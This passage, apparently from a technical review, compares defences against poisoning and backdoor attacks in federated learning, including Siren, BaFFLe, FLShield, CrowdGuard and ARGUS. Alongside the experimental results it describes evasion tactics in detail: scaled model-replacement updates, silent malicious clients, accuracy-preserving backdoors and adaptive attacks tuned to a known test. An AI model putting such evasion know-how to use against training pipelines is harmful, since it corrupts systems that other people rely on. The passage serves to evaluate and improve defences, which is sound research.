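| Fashion-MNIST, skewed, 40% | Label-flipping | 90.53 | 89.89 | 85.14 | Below 80 |
| CIFAR-10, even, 40% | Sign-flipping | 55.33 | 51.58 | 41.53 | 34.25 |
| CIFAR-10, even, 40% | Label-flipping | 55.33 | 49.82 | 44.72 | 37.21 |
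| CIFAR-10, even, 80% | Sign-flipping | 55.33 | 45.50 | Cannot run | 9.99 |
| CIFAR-10, even, 80% | Label-flipping | 55.33 | 43.52 | Cannot run | 9.60 |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with 80% malicious clients, Siren reached at least 84%. Some loss is unavoidable because only two of the ten clients supply honest training data. Krum cannot run with eight malicious clients out of ten. It compares each update with its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones, and 10 − 8 − 2 leaves none. Siren also remained effective with 50 and 200 clients.

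These are good results against attackers who want to wreck the model, but the comparison favours Siren. Its server had 100 clean examples from the same collection as the clients' data, while Krum and the median use no clean data. Guo and colleagues describe FLTrust, a rival that does use clean data, whose server trains its own model and gives more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as its own, but they left it out of their experiments. They also tuned Siren's thresholds on the same three attacks they reported on, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks they did not foresee.

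In another experiment, the server had no defence for the first ten rounds while 40% of the clients flipped the signs of their updates. Only Siren recovered a normal model afterwards. BaFFLe depends on a clean history, whereas Siren's clients can repair a damaged model by training it on their own data, then use the result as a baseline for comparison. This probably works less well against a backdoor, because a client that starts from a backdoored global model may keep the backdoor in its own model. Training on clean local data does not specifically remove it.

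### Does a poisoned model always set off an alarm?

Guo and colleagues say that a poisoned global model is guaranteed to set off an alarm if at least one client is honest. This may be close to true of sign-flipping, which can destroy the model's accuracy. It is not true of backdoors, because the alarm depends on overall accuracy, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor without changing main-task accuracy.

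BaFFLe's clients, by contrast, look at errors class by class. In the invented example above, seven extra mistakes in 500 pictures were enough for a client to reject the model. A Siren client with a tolerance of four points, testing the same model on the same pictures, would raise an alarm only after more than 20 extra mistakes, if its own last model was as accurate as the old global one.

The server runs its accuracy and angle tests only after a client raises an alarm. An attacker can therefore keep the malicious clients silent and send an update scaled up for model replacement. If no other client raises an alarm, the update goes into the average untested. The server might well have caught it by testing, because adding a tenfold update to the global model moves the model ten times too far, and such a model may classify ordinary pictures badly.

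If the clients used the alarm rule as printed, they would raise alarms much more often, but this would not solve the problem. Suppose the honest clients all raise needless alarms and one malicious client stays silent with an accurate, backdoored model. Because the silent client does as well as the alarming ones in the server's check, the server treats the alarms as false and uses only the silent client's update.

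Even when the server does test a model, its 100 examples are spread over ten classes, so it has only about ten of each. If a backdoor makes the model misclassify a whole class that it used to get 90% right, accuracy on the server's test falls by about nine points, which is still within the ten-point margin. A backdoor for cars in front of striped walls would lower accuracy far less.

Guo and colleagues did test one targeted attack, in which malicious clients change the labels of one or a few classes and scale up their updates. On CIFAR-10 they used a somewhat larger network for this test. They measured the attack by the model's confidence in the wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence reached 1 under both Krum and the median, so the attack succeeded completely, while Siren stopped it. Yet the poisoned model trained with the median had a higher overall accuracy (67.69%) than the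 model that Siren protected (65.47%), so choosing between the two by overall accuracy would have favored the poisoned one.

So Siren can stop some targeted attacks, but the result does not show why the server started its checks. The scaled updates may have lowered the model's accuracy for a round, or, if the software followed the printed alarm rule, clients may have been raising alarms all along. An attacker who preserved accuracy would be a harder test. Guo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade a known defence, but they expected Siren to cope with new attacks "as long as the attacks attempt to degrade the global model's performance", which a backdoor attacker does not try to do.

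Siren and BaFFLe can't be fairly ranked by their published figures, because BaFFLe's results are counts of missed attacks and false alarms for backdoors in a mature model, while most of Siren's are accuracies under attacks meant to ruin a young one. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, reports major inconsistencies of this kind throughout the field, in what researchers assume attackers can do and in how they evaluate defences.

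### Siren+ and the use of noise

The server tests the clients' models one by one, so it has to see each client's update separately. This rules out secure aggregation and leaves clients exposed if the server tries to reconstruct their data. *Siren+* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with local differential privacy, where each client adds random noise during training so that its update reveals less about any single record. Noise normally hampers defences that inspect updates, but Guo and colleagues point out that it does not interfere with the alarms. They report that Siren+ outperformed existing defences when attackers tried both to poison the model and to infer private data.

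The server's own checks are more exposed to the noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that existing defences can filter out malicious clients that skip the required noise, but the noise hides those that add it. Siren's angle test looks especially vulnerable. In a model with very many weights, two independent lists of random numbers are almost exactly at right angles to each other. If the noise is much larger than the real changes, the angle between any two updates will therefore be close to 90 degrees, which is Siren's cutoff.

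Noise can also affect the alarms through the model that a client compares with the global model. In CoSIFL, which combines alarms with the same kind of privacy, each client keeps the model that it trained with noise and uses it for the next comparison. That model will tend to be less accurate, so a poisoned global model needs less accuracy to avoid an alarm.

Xie and colleagues also pay clients to raise accurate alarms. Client k receives a share of the total reward equal to

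α_k γ_k B_k / Σ α_j γ_j B_j

where B is the number of examples it trains on at a time, γ the reliability of its alarms, and α a measure of how closely its data resembles everyone else's. If two clients differ only in reliability, at 0.9 and 0.6, they split the money 60 to 40. This gives selfish clients a reason to report honestly, but an attacker may value the backdoor more than the reward. The factor α also pays clients less for unusual data, although such clients may be the only ones with pictures that reveal a backdoor's side effects.

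The server still needs clean data. Guo and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the clients' data as a whole, and in their experiments they took 100 from the training set before dividing up the rest. A real operator would have to collect and label such examples without looking at the clients' data. A server that has them and can see every update could also test the updates in every round, without waiting for an alarm.

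## The case for testing updates before they are merged

BaFFLe's clients test the global model after the server has averaged all the updates into it. Other researchers agree that clients make the best testers because they hold the data, but want clients to test the updates one at a time or in small batches before they are merged.

When the server averages ten updates, the nine from honest clients can hide much of the tenth's effect on how the model handles ordinary pictures. If the clients notice a problem anyway, the server has to discard all ten updates, and it still does not know which client sent the bad one. That client can attack again the next time the server picks it. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes this last problem, and argues that even a perfect test of the trained model would not save the training if secure aggregation concealed the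 attacker's identity.

The dilution argument does not fully apply to model replacement, in which the attacker scales up an update so that the backdoor survives averaging. A client that tests the average therefore tests the backdoored model at full strength. Testing before the merge still helps, because the scaled-up update by itself produces a model that has moved much too far and will probably misclassify ordinary pictures. An unscaled update would look harmless, but it would hardly change the average.

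So the attacker needs an update that passes when tested individually and still has an effect after averaging. This usually requires controlling many clients.

### Small batches and yes-or-no reports

Sending every update to every client would use a lot of bandwidth, so Zhao and colleagues test updates in batches. The server shuffles a round's K updates, divides them into d batches and averages each batch into a "sub-model". It sends each sub-model to e clients who did not contribute to it. In one of their set-ups, 50 clients train, the server forms ten sub-models of five updates each, and ten clients test three sub-models each. The 30 downloads total 110 megabytes for their CIFAR-10 network.

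Each tester runs the sub-model on its own data and reports, for each class, whether the sub-model classifies it correctly. Accuracy figures would give more information, but the reports are limited to yes or no so that a malicious client cannot boost a poisoned sub-model by reporting an absurdly high figure.

The server uses the reports to set how much each sub-model counts in the new global model. If r of the e testers object, the formula of Zhao and colleagues amounts to a weight of

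c = max(0, v × (1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²))

where v is the weight that remains after a single objection. They recommend v = 0.5. With ten testers, the weight is 0.5 after one objection, 0.47 after two, 0.38 after three, 0.22 after four and 0 after five. A single mistaken report therefore costs an honest batch half its influence, and it takes half of the testers to exclude the batch altogether. With three testers, the second objection excludes it. (The formula makes sense only from the first objection onwards. For three testers and no objections it gives 0, whereas a sub-model that nobody faults should presumably keep its full weight.)

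A client without pictures of cars cannot judge how a model handles cars, so skewed data requires one more step. At the start of each round, every client tells the server which classes it has enough examples of, for instance more than 100 pictures of cars. The server then chooses testers for each class. If it needs two testers for each handwritten digit and chooses a client that has enough examples of 1, 3 and 4, it needs only one more tester for each of those digits.

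Rare classes limit how small the batches can be, because the server forms only as many sub-models as there are clients with enough data from the rarest class. If only four of the 50 chosen clients had enough pictures of deer, the server would form four sub-models of twelve or thirteen updates each, and a single poisoned update would again be mixed with about a dozen honest ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested how batch size affects an attack by scaling a poisoned update by ten and averaging it with between one and nine honest updates. The resulting sub-model was accurate on both ordinary and backdoored pictures only when the batch contained ten updates, matching the scaling factor. In much smaller batches, the poisoned update overshot and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell sharply, which honest testers can see.

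An attacker who knows the batch size can scale the poisoned update by that number instead. With ten batches of five, scaling by five produces an accurate sub-model with a working backdoor, but the final average dilutes that sub-model tenfold. To backdoor all ten sub-models this way, the attacker would need one client in each batch, or a fifth of the clients chosen. Because the server shuffles the updates, some batches would probably get two poisoned updates and overshoot, while others would get none. A large group of attackers might still do considerable damage, but a lone attacker would struggle.

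In the main backdoor experiment, the attacker planted the car-to-bird backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues in a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker did this once the model's ordinary accuracy was about 90%, because backdoors planted earlier faded within 20 rounds. One of ten sub-models carried the finished backdoor. The attack succeeded if nobody reported that sub-model, and also if the server reduced its weight to 0.75. At a weight of 0.5, which corresponds to one report, backdoor accuracy fell to about 15%. With two reports, it fell to 10%.

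These figures show what a report achieves once a client has made it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an honest client would make one. That depends on whether the backdoor damages some class on clean data. An update that overshoots will cause such damage, as will one that relabels a whole class. An attacker with enough clients doesn't need to scale its updates and may leave nothing to report. Zhao and colleagues also left out backdoors triggered by a patch of pixels, arguing that an attacker cannot edit the pictures that an honest client gives to the model.

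Their scheme needs few testers per batch because a single honest report is enough to weaken an attack. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and three testers per sub-model, they calculate a probability of 0.0003 that a sub-model contains one poisoned update and goes to three malicious testers. Zhang, Shu and Jia (2022), in *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning*, tried to make such reports more dependable with group testing, which finds a few bad items by testing items in mixtures. They used the COMP algorithm, which clears every item that appears in at least one clean mixture and suspects the rest. They found their scheme effective against semantic backdoors with up to 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

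### Blended models and class-by-class losses

Small random batches mix honest and malicious updates, but testing updates one at a time also has drawbacks. A client that photographs mostly dogs and boats trains a model that may do badly on another client's photos of cars, although nobody has tampered with it. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between testing local models and testing the merged model the "validation subject dilemma". A single local model generalises poorly and may expose its owner's data, whereas an attacker could block training by making the merged model fail its test in every round. *FLShield* proposes testing blends of similar updates, which it calls representative models.

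One version of FLShield builds a blend around each client's update. If G is the current global model and ω the client's update, the blend is

E = G + (1 − τ)ω + τū

where ū is a weighted mean of the other clients' updates. An update u counts in proportion to s/|u|. Here s is the cosine of the angle between u and ω, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees, and |u| is the length of u. Updates that resemble ω therefore count most, and dividing by the length keeps an oversized update from dominating the mean. Kabir and colleagues set τ to 0.75, so the client's own update supplies only a quarter of the change. When they set τ to 0 and tested the local models directly, the defence failed.

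The other version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. This takes less computing and suits systems with many clients, but in a small group a cluster is more likely to mix honest and malicious updates. Both versions assume that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones. This was true on average in the experiments, even with skewed data.

The testers do not count mistakes. They measure loss, which also registers how confident the model is. For one example, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For each class y, tester v computes the loss impact per class:

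LIPC_y(E, v) = average of [loss of G − loss of E] over v's examples of class y

A positive loss impact means the blend improves on the current global model. Suppose a tester has three pictures of cars. The current model gives "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and the blend gives 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85. The average loss rises from 0.13 to 0.34, so the loss impact for cars is about −0.22. The blend still labels all three cars correctly, so a count of mistakes would not change.

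Each tester sends the server one such value per class for every blend it tests. The server filters out suspicious reports, averages the rest and ranks the blends by their worst class. With four invented blends and three classes, the averages might look like this:

| Blend | Car | Bird | Ship | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
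| C | −0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| D | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Blend C damages one class and improves the others, so it would rank first by the mean but ranks last by the minimum. Kabir and colleagues use the minimum for this reason. In an attack that relabelled cars as trucks, the final model recognised 83.6% of cars when they ranked by the minimum and 73.0% when they ranked by the mean.

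The server keeps the top half of the ranking, A and B here, and takes the individual updates corresponding to them. It scales down any that are too large and averages them into the new global model. It does not average the blends because even good ones contain small amounts of malicious updates. In one test, these made up only 8.6% of the total, but averaging the blends produced a backdoor accuracy of 51%, compared with 0.43% when averaging the individual updates.

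In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, 40% of the clients were malicious. In one attack they relabelled cars as trucks, and in the other they split a pixel patch among themselves to make the model classify images with the patch as birds. The FLAME defence clusters updates on the server, clips them and adds noise.

| Defence | Cars recognised after relabelling | Backdoor accuracy, split patch | Main-task accuracy, split patch |
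|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.65 | 66.27 | 78.94 |
| Perfect removal of malicious updates | 83.60 | 2.75 | 79.06 |
| FLTrust | 57.20 | 20.15 | 77.45 |
| FLAME | 48.92 | 4.68 | 78.81 |
| FLShield with clusters | 81.10 | 1.73 | 79.75 |
| FLShield with one blend per client | 83.60 | 1.69 | 77.85 |

FLShield also stopped a semantic backdoor that made the model classify green cars as birds. Backdoor accuracy was 100% without a defence and 0% with either version of FLShield. In tests on skewed Fashion-MNIST data, including one where half of each client's pictures came from a single class, it did about as well as perfect removal. However, those tests used a relabelling attack, which is easier to notice than a hidden trigger. Another test used the split trigger on loan records, which were naturally skewed because each client held one American state's loans. The version with one blend per client did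 worse there, while the cluster version remained effective.

Kabir and colleagues found that measuring loss worked much better than measuring accuracy per class against a relabelling attack. With loss, the server accepted none of the malicious blends, and the final model recognised 89% of the pictures in the attacked class. With accuracy per class, the server accepted 26% of the malicious blends, and the model recognised only 25% of those pictures.

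The proposed explanation is that a training batch holds a fixed number of pictures, so each backdoored picture replaces a clean one and the attacker's model improves less on clean data than honest models do. Malicious blends reached the top half only when the attacker put very few poisoned pictures in each batch. Using fewer than eight failed to plant the backdoor even without a defence, and four gave a backdoor accuracy of 3.31%. An attacker with more computing time could perhaps make up the deficit by training longer on clean pictures, so the limit of eight probably depends on the training settings.

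Keeping exactly half of the blends guarantees that some are selected in every round without a threshold, but it discards about half of them even when nobody is attacking. In the invented example, blend D might come from honest clients who own few pictures of cars. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the version with one blend per client removed every malicious update and about 13% of the honest ones. Kabir and colleagues describe this loss of honest updates partly as a benefit, since the discarded ones tend to generalise poorly. They designed FLShield only for classification, and its class-by-class scores have no obvious counterpart in text generation.

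### Looking inside the network

Rieger and colleagues go further in CrowdGuard, where clients test each local model separately and check its internal calculations as well as its answers. A neural network passes a picture through several layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and only the last layer names a class. A careful attacker can keep the answers on clean pictures unchanged, but Rieger and colleagues argue that the attacker must still change some neurons in the earlier, hidden layers to make the network respond to the trigger. Those changes can show up on clean pictures even when the answers stay the same.

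The server sends each client all the local models of the round, inside trusted execution environments so that nobody can read them. Each client then does the following:

1. It runs its own pictures through the global model and every local model, and records the output of every layer.
2. For each picture and layer, it measures how far each local model's output lies from the global model's. It uses both the straight-line distance and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.
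3. It compares each distance with the one for its own local model, which it knows to be honest, and exaggerates the differences.
4. It averages the results over all pictures of the same class but keeps classes and layers apart.
5. It reduces the resulting table to one number per model with principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which the models differ most.
6. It tests whether these numbers look like a single group. If they don't, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and returns to step 5.

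In step 3, the client takes the ratio of the two distances, subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign. Suppose its own model is at a distance of 2.0 from the global model, another honest model at 2.2 and a poisoned one at 3.0. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.5. Subtracting 1 gives 0.1 and 0.5, and squaring gives 0.01 and 0.25. The poisoned model's value is now 25 times the honest model's, up from 5 times before squaring.

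Step 6 assumes that fewer than half of the models are malicious, so the median should belong to an honest one. Honest models should scatter about equally on either side of it. The client therefore measures how far the models above and below the median lie from it and compares the two sets of distances. It uses three statistical tests, each at a significance level of 1%, to check for differences in the mean, spread and overall shape, and two further rules to detect single outliers. If any of the five detects a difference or an outlier, the client removes a cluster. It then repeats the analysis because attackers may plant different backdoors, which may fall into different clusters. A safeguard stops the removal before it reaches half of the models.

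The client then reports a verdict on each model. The server combines the verdicts, discounting dishonest ones, and averages the models that pass. Unlike BaFFLe, CrowdGuard needs no history of clean models, and training can continue while the attack is under way.

CrowdGuard's main experiment was a hard test, with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and each client holding 2,560 CIFAR-10 images from a single class. The attackers planted a backdoor triggered by cars in front of striped walls and used the constrain-and-scale method to keep their weights close to the global model's. CrowdGuard identified all nine poisoned models and raised no false alarms. Backdoor accuracy was 80% without a defence and 0% with CrowdGuard, and main-task accuracy was 62%, the same as without an attack.

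Rieger and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. They tried different kinds of skew, both patch and relabelling backdoors, two backdoors at once, training data that was 10% to 90% poisoned, and 100 clients of which up to 49% were attackers. They also gave each of ten clients a class that no other client had, so no other client could test its model on that class. The method detected every poisoned model in all of these tests, again with no false alarms.

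The one exception was the first round of training from a random start, when the test could not tell poisoned models from honest ones at all. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but their list of results implies that it rejected every model. The failure did no harm because all the models were still changing so much that backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%. Detection was perfect again from the next round on.

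In the same comparison, the scheme of Zhao and colleagues failed to stop the attack. Backdoor accuracy was 100%, compared with 80% without any defence. The attack left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so testers who looked only at the model's answers had little to report. In a separate re-test, BaFFLe let through a backdoor with 80% accuracy. These results come from a rival team, and the comparison with Zhao and colleagues covers a single round. Every backdoor accuracy in that comparison is 0, 80 or 100%, which may mean that the researchers measured it on very few pictures. Still, the comparison confirms the weakness that Zhao and colleagues' own experiments left open.

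CrowdGuard has broader evidence than BaFFLe, which was tested on fifteen poisoned models. Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard in roughly fifty settings, most with nine poisoned models to find. But nearly all of these tests used one dataset of small photographs and one network, with a few more on handwritten digits. Most also used one attack method, constrain-and-scale, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues devised before CrowdGuard existed. Rieger and colleagues did test an attack aimed at CrowdGuard, in which the attacker first trained an honest model and then tried to imitate its hidden-layer outputs while adding the backdoor. CrowdGuard caught this attacker more easily than one who kept the weights close to the global model's. Rieger and colleagues think this is because the attacker did not know other clients' data. If they are right, an attacker whose pictures closely resemble other clients'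 should find the imitation easier. BaFFLe is also weak against such attackers.

The method requires a lot of computation and communication because every client tests every model. With 20 clients, the server sends about 400 models per round, and with 1,000 clients it would send a million. Testing 20 small models took a client 29.5 seconds inside the protected area of an ordinary processor, or 12.8 seconds on a graphics card outside it. Rieger and colleagues have small groups of institutions in mind, such as hospitals. For larger systems, they suggest choosing only some of the clients as testers, which brings back the risk of picking a malicious majority.

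### Neighbours instead of a server

Some groups train a shared model without a server. Each participant trains its own model, sends it to a few neighbours and averages it with the models it receives from them. There is no single merged global model for BaFFLe's clients to vote on, so participants can only test one another's models. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for backdoors in this setting, describes research on defences here as fragmented and much less mature than research on systems with a server.

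Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, accept that peers should judge one another but object to judging by private data. If a hospital votes against an update because it did badly on the hospital's own records, no other hospital can check the claim. In PoCQ, small committees compare each update with others that they already hold. They look at the size of the changes in each layer and the direction of the update as a whole, then publish these numbers with their votes so that others can recalculate them. On medical images with skewed data, this improved the precision of detection by 49% over the best existing scheme. The five attacks tested were general attempts to corrupt the model, such as random noise and sign-flipping, so it would be risky to assume that the method works as well against a carefully disguised backdoor. It also makes no use of data that the attacker has never seen,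 which was the original reason for having clients test updates.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system that still tests models on private data but has the testers produce evidence that others can compare. Each node tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. When a model arrives, the node takes a few of its own pictures, at most one per class in the experiments. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign the other pictures to that class. If a patch works often enough, the node treats the model as suspicious.

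Skewed data makes this search unreliable by itself. A neighbour with mostly pictures of dogs will send a model that leans towards "dog", and almost any patch may make it answer "dog". So the node asks the sender's other neighbours, who have received the same model, what patches they have found. If the model contains a real backdoor, they should all have found roughly the same patch in the same place. Patches from false alarms depend on each tester's own pictures and look random. The node rejects the model only if enough of the others return a similar patch. Biswas and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of random patches and set the similarity threshold so that such pairs would rarely count as similar. A node permanently ignores a neighbour whose models it repeatedly rejects.

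In the main experiments, two of the 16 nodes were attackers and each node had three neighbours. The trigger was a small square in the bottom right corner of the image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The figures are percentages.

| | CIFAR-10, strong skew | CIFAR-10, moderate skew | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor accuracy, no defence | 78.0 | 72.4 | 99.8 | 46.9 |
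| Backdoor accuracy, ARGUS | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Main-task accuracy, ARGUS | 45.6 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| Main-task accuracy, perfect removal of attackers' models | 48.4 | 54.7 | 73.5 | 48.2 |

Biswas and colleagues also measured the effect of having neighbours confirm what a node finds. Nodes that relied only on their own search stopped the backdoor almost completely, but under strong skew they rejected 82% of the models they received, and main-task accuracy was 13 points lower than with perfect removal. With the neighbours' confirmation, the rejection rate fell to 14%, close to the attackers' share of the nodes. This is good evidence that testers with skewed data can correct one another's false alarms if they compare their findings as well as their verdicts.

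ARGUS needs enough honest neighbours around every node, and the attackers in these tests all used the same trigger. It also looks only for small patches, so it does not cover semantic backdoors, which Andreina and colleagues designed BaFFLe's test to detect. For example, an image of a car in front of a striped wall contains no patch for ARGUS to reconstruct.

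## Does a backdoor show up in error rates on clean data?

BaFFLe's clients count a new global model's mistakes on their own clean images, so the scheme works only if planting a backdoor changes those mistakes. Andreina and colleagues expect that it will, because a new backdoor is "likely to boost the error rate for one or a few classes". Rieger and colleagues call this assumption "not practical", since an attacker will always try to keep the model's answers on clean inputs unchanged.

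BaFFLe and CrowdGuard define a backdoor in nearly the same way, and a backdoor that fully met the definition would pass any test that counts errors. The two papers differ on how close an attacker can come to such a backdoor without the testers' images. But Rieger and colleagues also credit CrowdGuard's resistance to adaptive attackers to data those attackers cannot see, so the difference is smaller than it looks. They think traces of a backdoor survive in the network's hidden layers, while BaFFLe works only if those traces affect the network's predictions.

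Overall accuracy cannot show whether a backdoor raises the error rate of one particular class. In CrowdGuard's main experiment, the attack, with no defense in place, lowered main-task accuracy from 62.0% to 61.5%. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that is 50 more mistakes. Spread evenly over the ten classes, they would be hard to notice, but if they were all among the 1,000 car images, the error rate for cars would rise by five points.

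### BaFFLe's missed attacks

With a quorum of five, the share of poisoned models that BaFFLe missed depended heavily on the look-back window. The percentage ranges below cover three ways of splitting the data between the server and clients.

| Look-back window | CIFAR-10, clients vote | CIFAR-10, clients and server vote | FEMNIST, clients vote | FEMNIST, clients and server vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
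| 10 | 0–10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20–60 | 0–20 | 0–10 | 0–10 |

At the chosen window of 20, the vote detected every backdoored model. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a longer history contains many small outliers, which make a new one look less unusual.

The total failure on FEMNIST at a window of 10 is stranger. The attack there relabelled a whole class, so any client with pictures of that class should have seen the poisoned model misclassify nearly all of them. Andreina and colleagues conclude that the window was too short. But the server, testing alone, also raised no false alarms at that setting, so it accepted every model, clean or poisoned. A rule that rejects any score above the recent average should sometimes reject a clean model. Perhaps the test had stopped working altogether, because of a software fault or some quirk of the scores, rather than merely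 being too weak.

These rates are based on very few attacks. The experiment as described has three attacks in each of five runs, so the miss rates should be multiples of one fifteenth. The printed miss rates are all multiples of one tenth, and their standard deviations are consistent with two counted attacks per run, or ten in all. If so, a defence that caught all ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With fifteen attacks, that upper limit would have been 18%.

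### An attacker who knows the test

Andreina and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who knew the local test, the window and the quorum. The attacker trained the model to misclassify only the backdoor pictures in the attacker's own dataset, and submitted updates that passed the test on that dataset. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed on CIFAR-10.

| Server's share of the data | Attack | Clients vote | Server alone | Clients and server vote |
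|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Adaptive | 11.1 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 5% | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Ordinary | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Adaptive | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

The rates move in steps of one ninth, which suggests nine attacks per cell. That is an inference from the numbers, since the description of the experiments does not mention nine. On this reading, the client voters missed one adaptive attack in 27 and one ordinary attack in 27. Knowing the test gained the attacker nothing measurable against them, though one miss in 27 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 16%. (The ordinary attack that got through also contradicts the clean zero for the same window in the earlier table.)

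The server alone missed six of 27 adaptive attacks. It missed three of nine with 10% of the data, none with 5% and three with 1%, so chance probably explains much of the variation. The overall result is still consistent with the argument for asking several clients.

Some of the adaptive models nearly passed the vote. Five or more clients objected to most of the models, but in the worst case that Andreina and colleagues describe, five of the ten clients judged the model wrongly, leaving exactly the five objections that the quorum requires.

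This attacker also had little data for testing. One client's dataset held perhaps 450 pictures, about 45 per class, so the attacker would have missed small side effects for the same reason an honest client would. An attacker who controlled 20 clients could pool 9,000 pictures, and one targeting an ordinary photo classifier could add public photographs. Neither collection would match the testers' data exactly, but either would allow a much finer check before submitting anything.

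### How hard were the attacks to notice?

Once the test worked, clients easily detected the FEMNIST attack. With a window of 20, raising the quorum from three to nine changed nothing, because all the clients detected the relabelled class.

The CIFAR-10 backdoor was subtler, but the attacker planted it by replacing the model in a single round. An honest round averages updates from ten clients, whereas a successful replacement gives everyone a model that one client has just trained on a few hundred pictures with that client's own mix of classes. Such a model may make different mistakes even if it contains no backdoor.

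To show that poisoned models have unusual error rates, Andreina and colleagues plot BaFFLe's results for class 7, which is "horse" in CIFAR-10's standard numbering, but their backdoor makes the model classify cars as birds. The unusual errors on horses help the defence because more clients can notice them, but they probably come more from the abrupt replacement of the model than from the backdoor. An attacker who changed the model gradually might not cause them.

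A different backdoor might also have been harder to notice. Möllering worked with several, and her thesis gives examples in which a server-side error-rate test detected the backdoor for cars with racing stripes but missed the one for green cars. These are single examples of an earlier and cruder test, but they suggest that the size of the side effects depends on the feature the attacker chooses. A perfect score on one feature is therefore weak evidence of how well detection would work on another.

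### CrowdGuard's re-test

Rieger and colleagues ran BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against the constrain-and-scale attack. They started from round 100 of training and allowed 30 clean rounds so the clients could build a history. BaFFLe did not stop the attack, and backdoor accuracy reached 80%. In the same setting, CrowdGuard correctly identified every poisoned and clean model.

BaFFLe's designers could fairly reply that they intended the defence for a mature model, and that even their early-start experiment waited until about round 530. A model at round 130 still changes a good deal between rounds, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was less converged. Large honest changes in the history make a large malicious change look normal. Rieger and colleagues were also proposing a rival defence, and they summarise the outcome in a single backdoor accuracy, which does not show how many attacks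 BaFFLe faced or how its voters split.

The re-test therefore shows that BaFFLe can fail when operators switch it on too early, but not that constrain-and-scale would go undetected in a mature model. However, operators have no clear way to tell when a model is mature enough, and a system that keeps learning from new data may never become as stable as a CIFAR-10 classifier after 10,000 rounds.

### What 45 pictures can reveal

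If the server keeps 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and divides the rest among 100 clients, each client has 450 on average, or about 45 per class. Misclassifying one more picture of a car then raises a client's error rate for cars by about 2.2 percentage points.

Suppose that a backdoor raises that error rate from 10% to 12%. How many pictures would a tester need to notice? If the tester tries the old model on one set of cars and the new model on another, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

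n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

pictures for each model. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Ten validating clients have about 450 pictures of cars between them.

Trying both models on the same pictures is far more efficient. Some cars are hard for any model, perhaps because they are blurred or half hidden, and with separate sets one model may happen to get more of them. With a shared set, a car that both models get right, or both get wrong, drops out of the comparison. Only the cars on which they differ count. Let b be the share of cars that the new model newly gets wrong and c the share that it newly gets right. The tester then needs about

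n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

pictures. If the new model breaks 3% of the cars and repairs 1%, the error rate still rises by two points, but 780 pictures are enough to detect the rise. If it breaks 2.1% and repairs 0.1%, about 420 will do. The saving depends on how closely the models agree. Two models whose mistakes were unrelated would need 3,800 again. This is another reason why BaFFLe works better late in training, when successive models differ little.

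Even so, 420 pictures is almost everything the ten clients have for that class, and BaFFLe does not pool their results, so each client votes using only its own 45. To pass a strict test at the 5% level, the new model must misclassify at least five cars that the old model got right and correct none that it got wrong, because five changes would all go in that direction by chance once in 32 times. Five more errors among a client's 45 cars would raise its error rate on cars by 11 percentage points.

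BaFFLe can use a much looser local test because the quorum filters out many mistaken votes. If each of ten independent voters wrongly objects to a clean model 20% of the time, five or more will object in about 3% of rounds, which is close to the false-alarm rate that Andreina and colleagues measured. But for the quorum to miss fewer than 5% of poisoned models, each voter must object to them about 70% of the time. A backdoor that adds one mistake among a client's 45 cars, and leaves the other classes alone, is unlikely to raise the objection rate from 20% to 70%. BaFFLe's high detection rates therefore suggest that the attacks in its experiments changed the clients' error counts by much more than one mistake.

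The local test already gets most of the benefit of pairing because it compares models on the same pictures, but it compares only error totals. If a new model misclassifies four cars that the previous model got right and correctly classifies four that it got wrong, the source-focused error for "car" does not change. A client that recorded which pictures had changed would find eight. Adding up these counts across clients would make the comparison even stronger, but a lying client could then report any number, whereas a vote limits it to 0 or 1.

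### A second re-test, on young models

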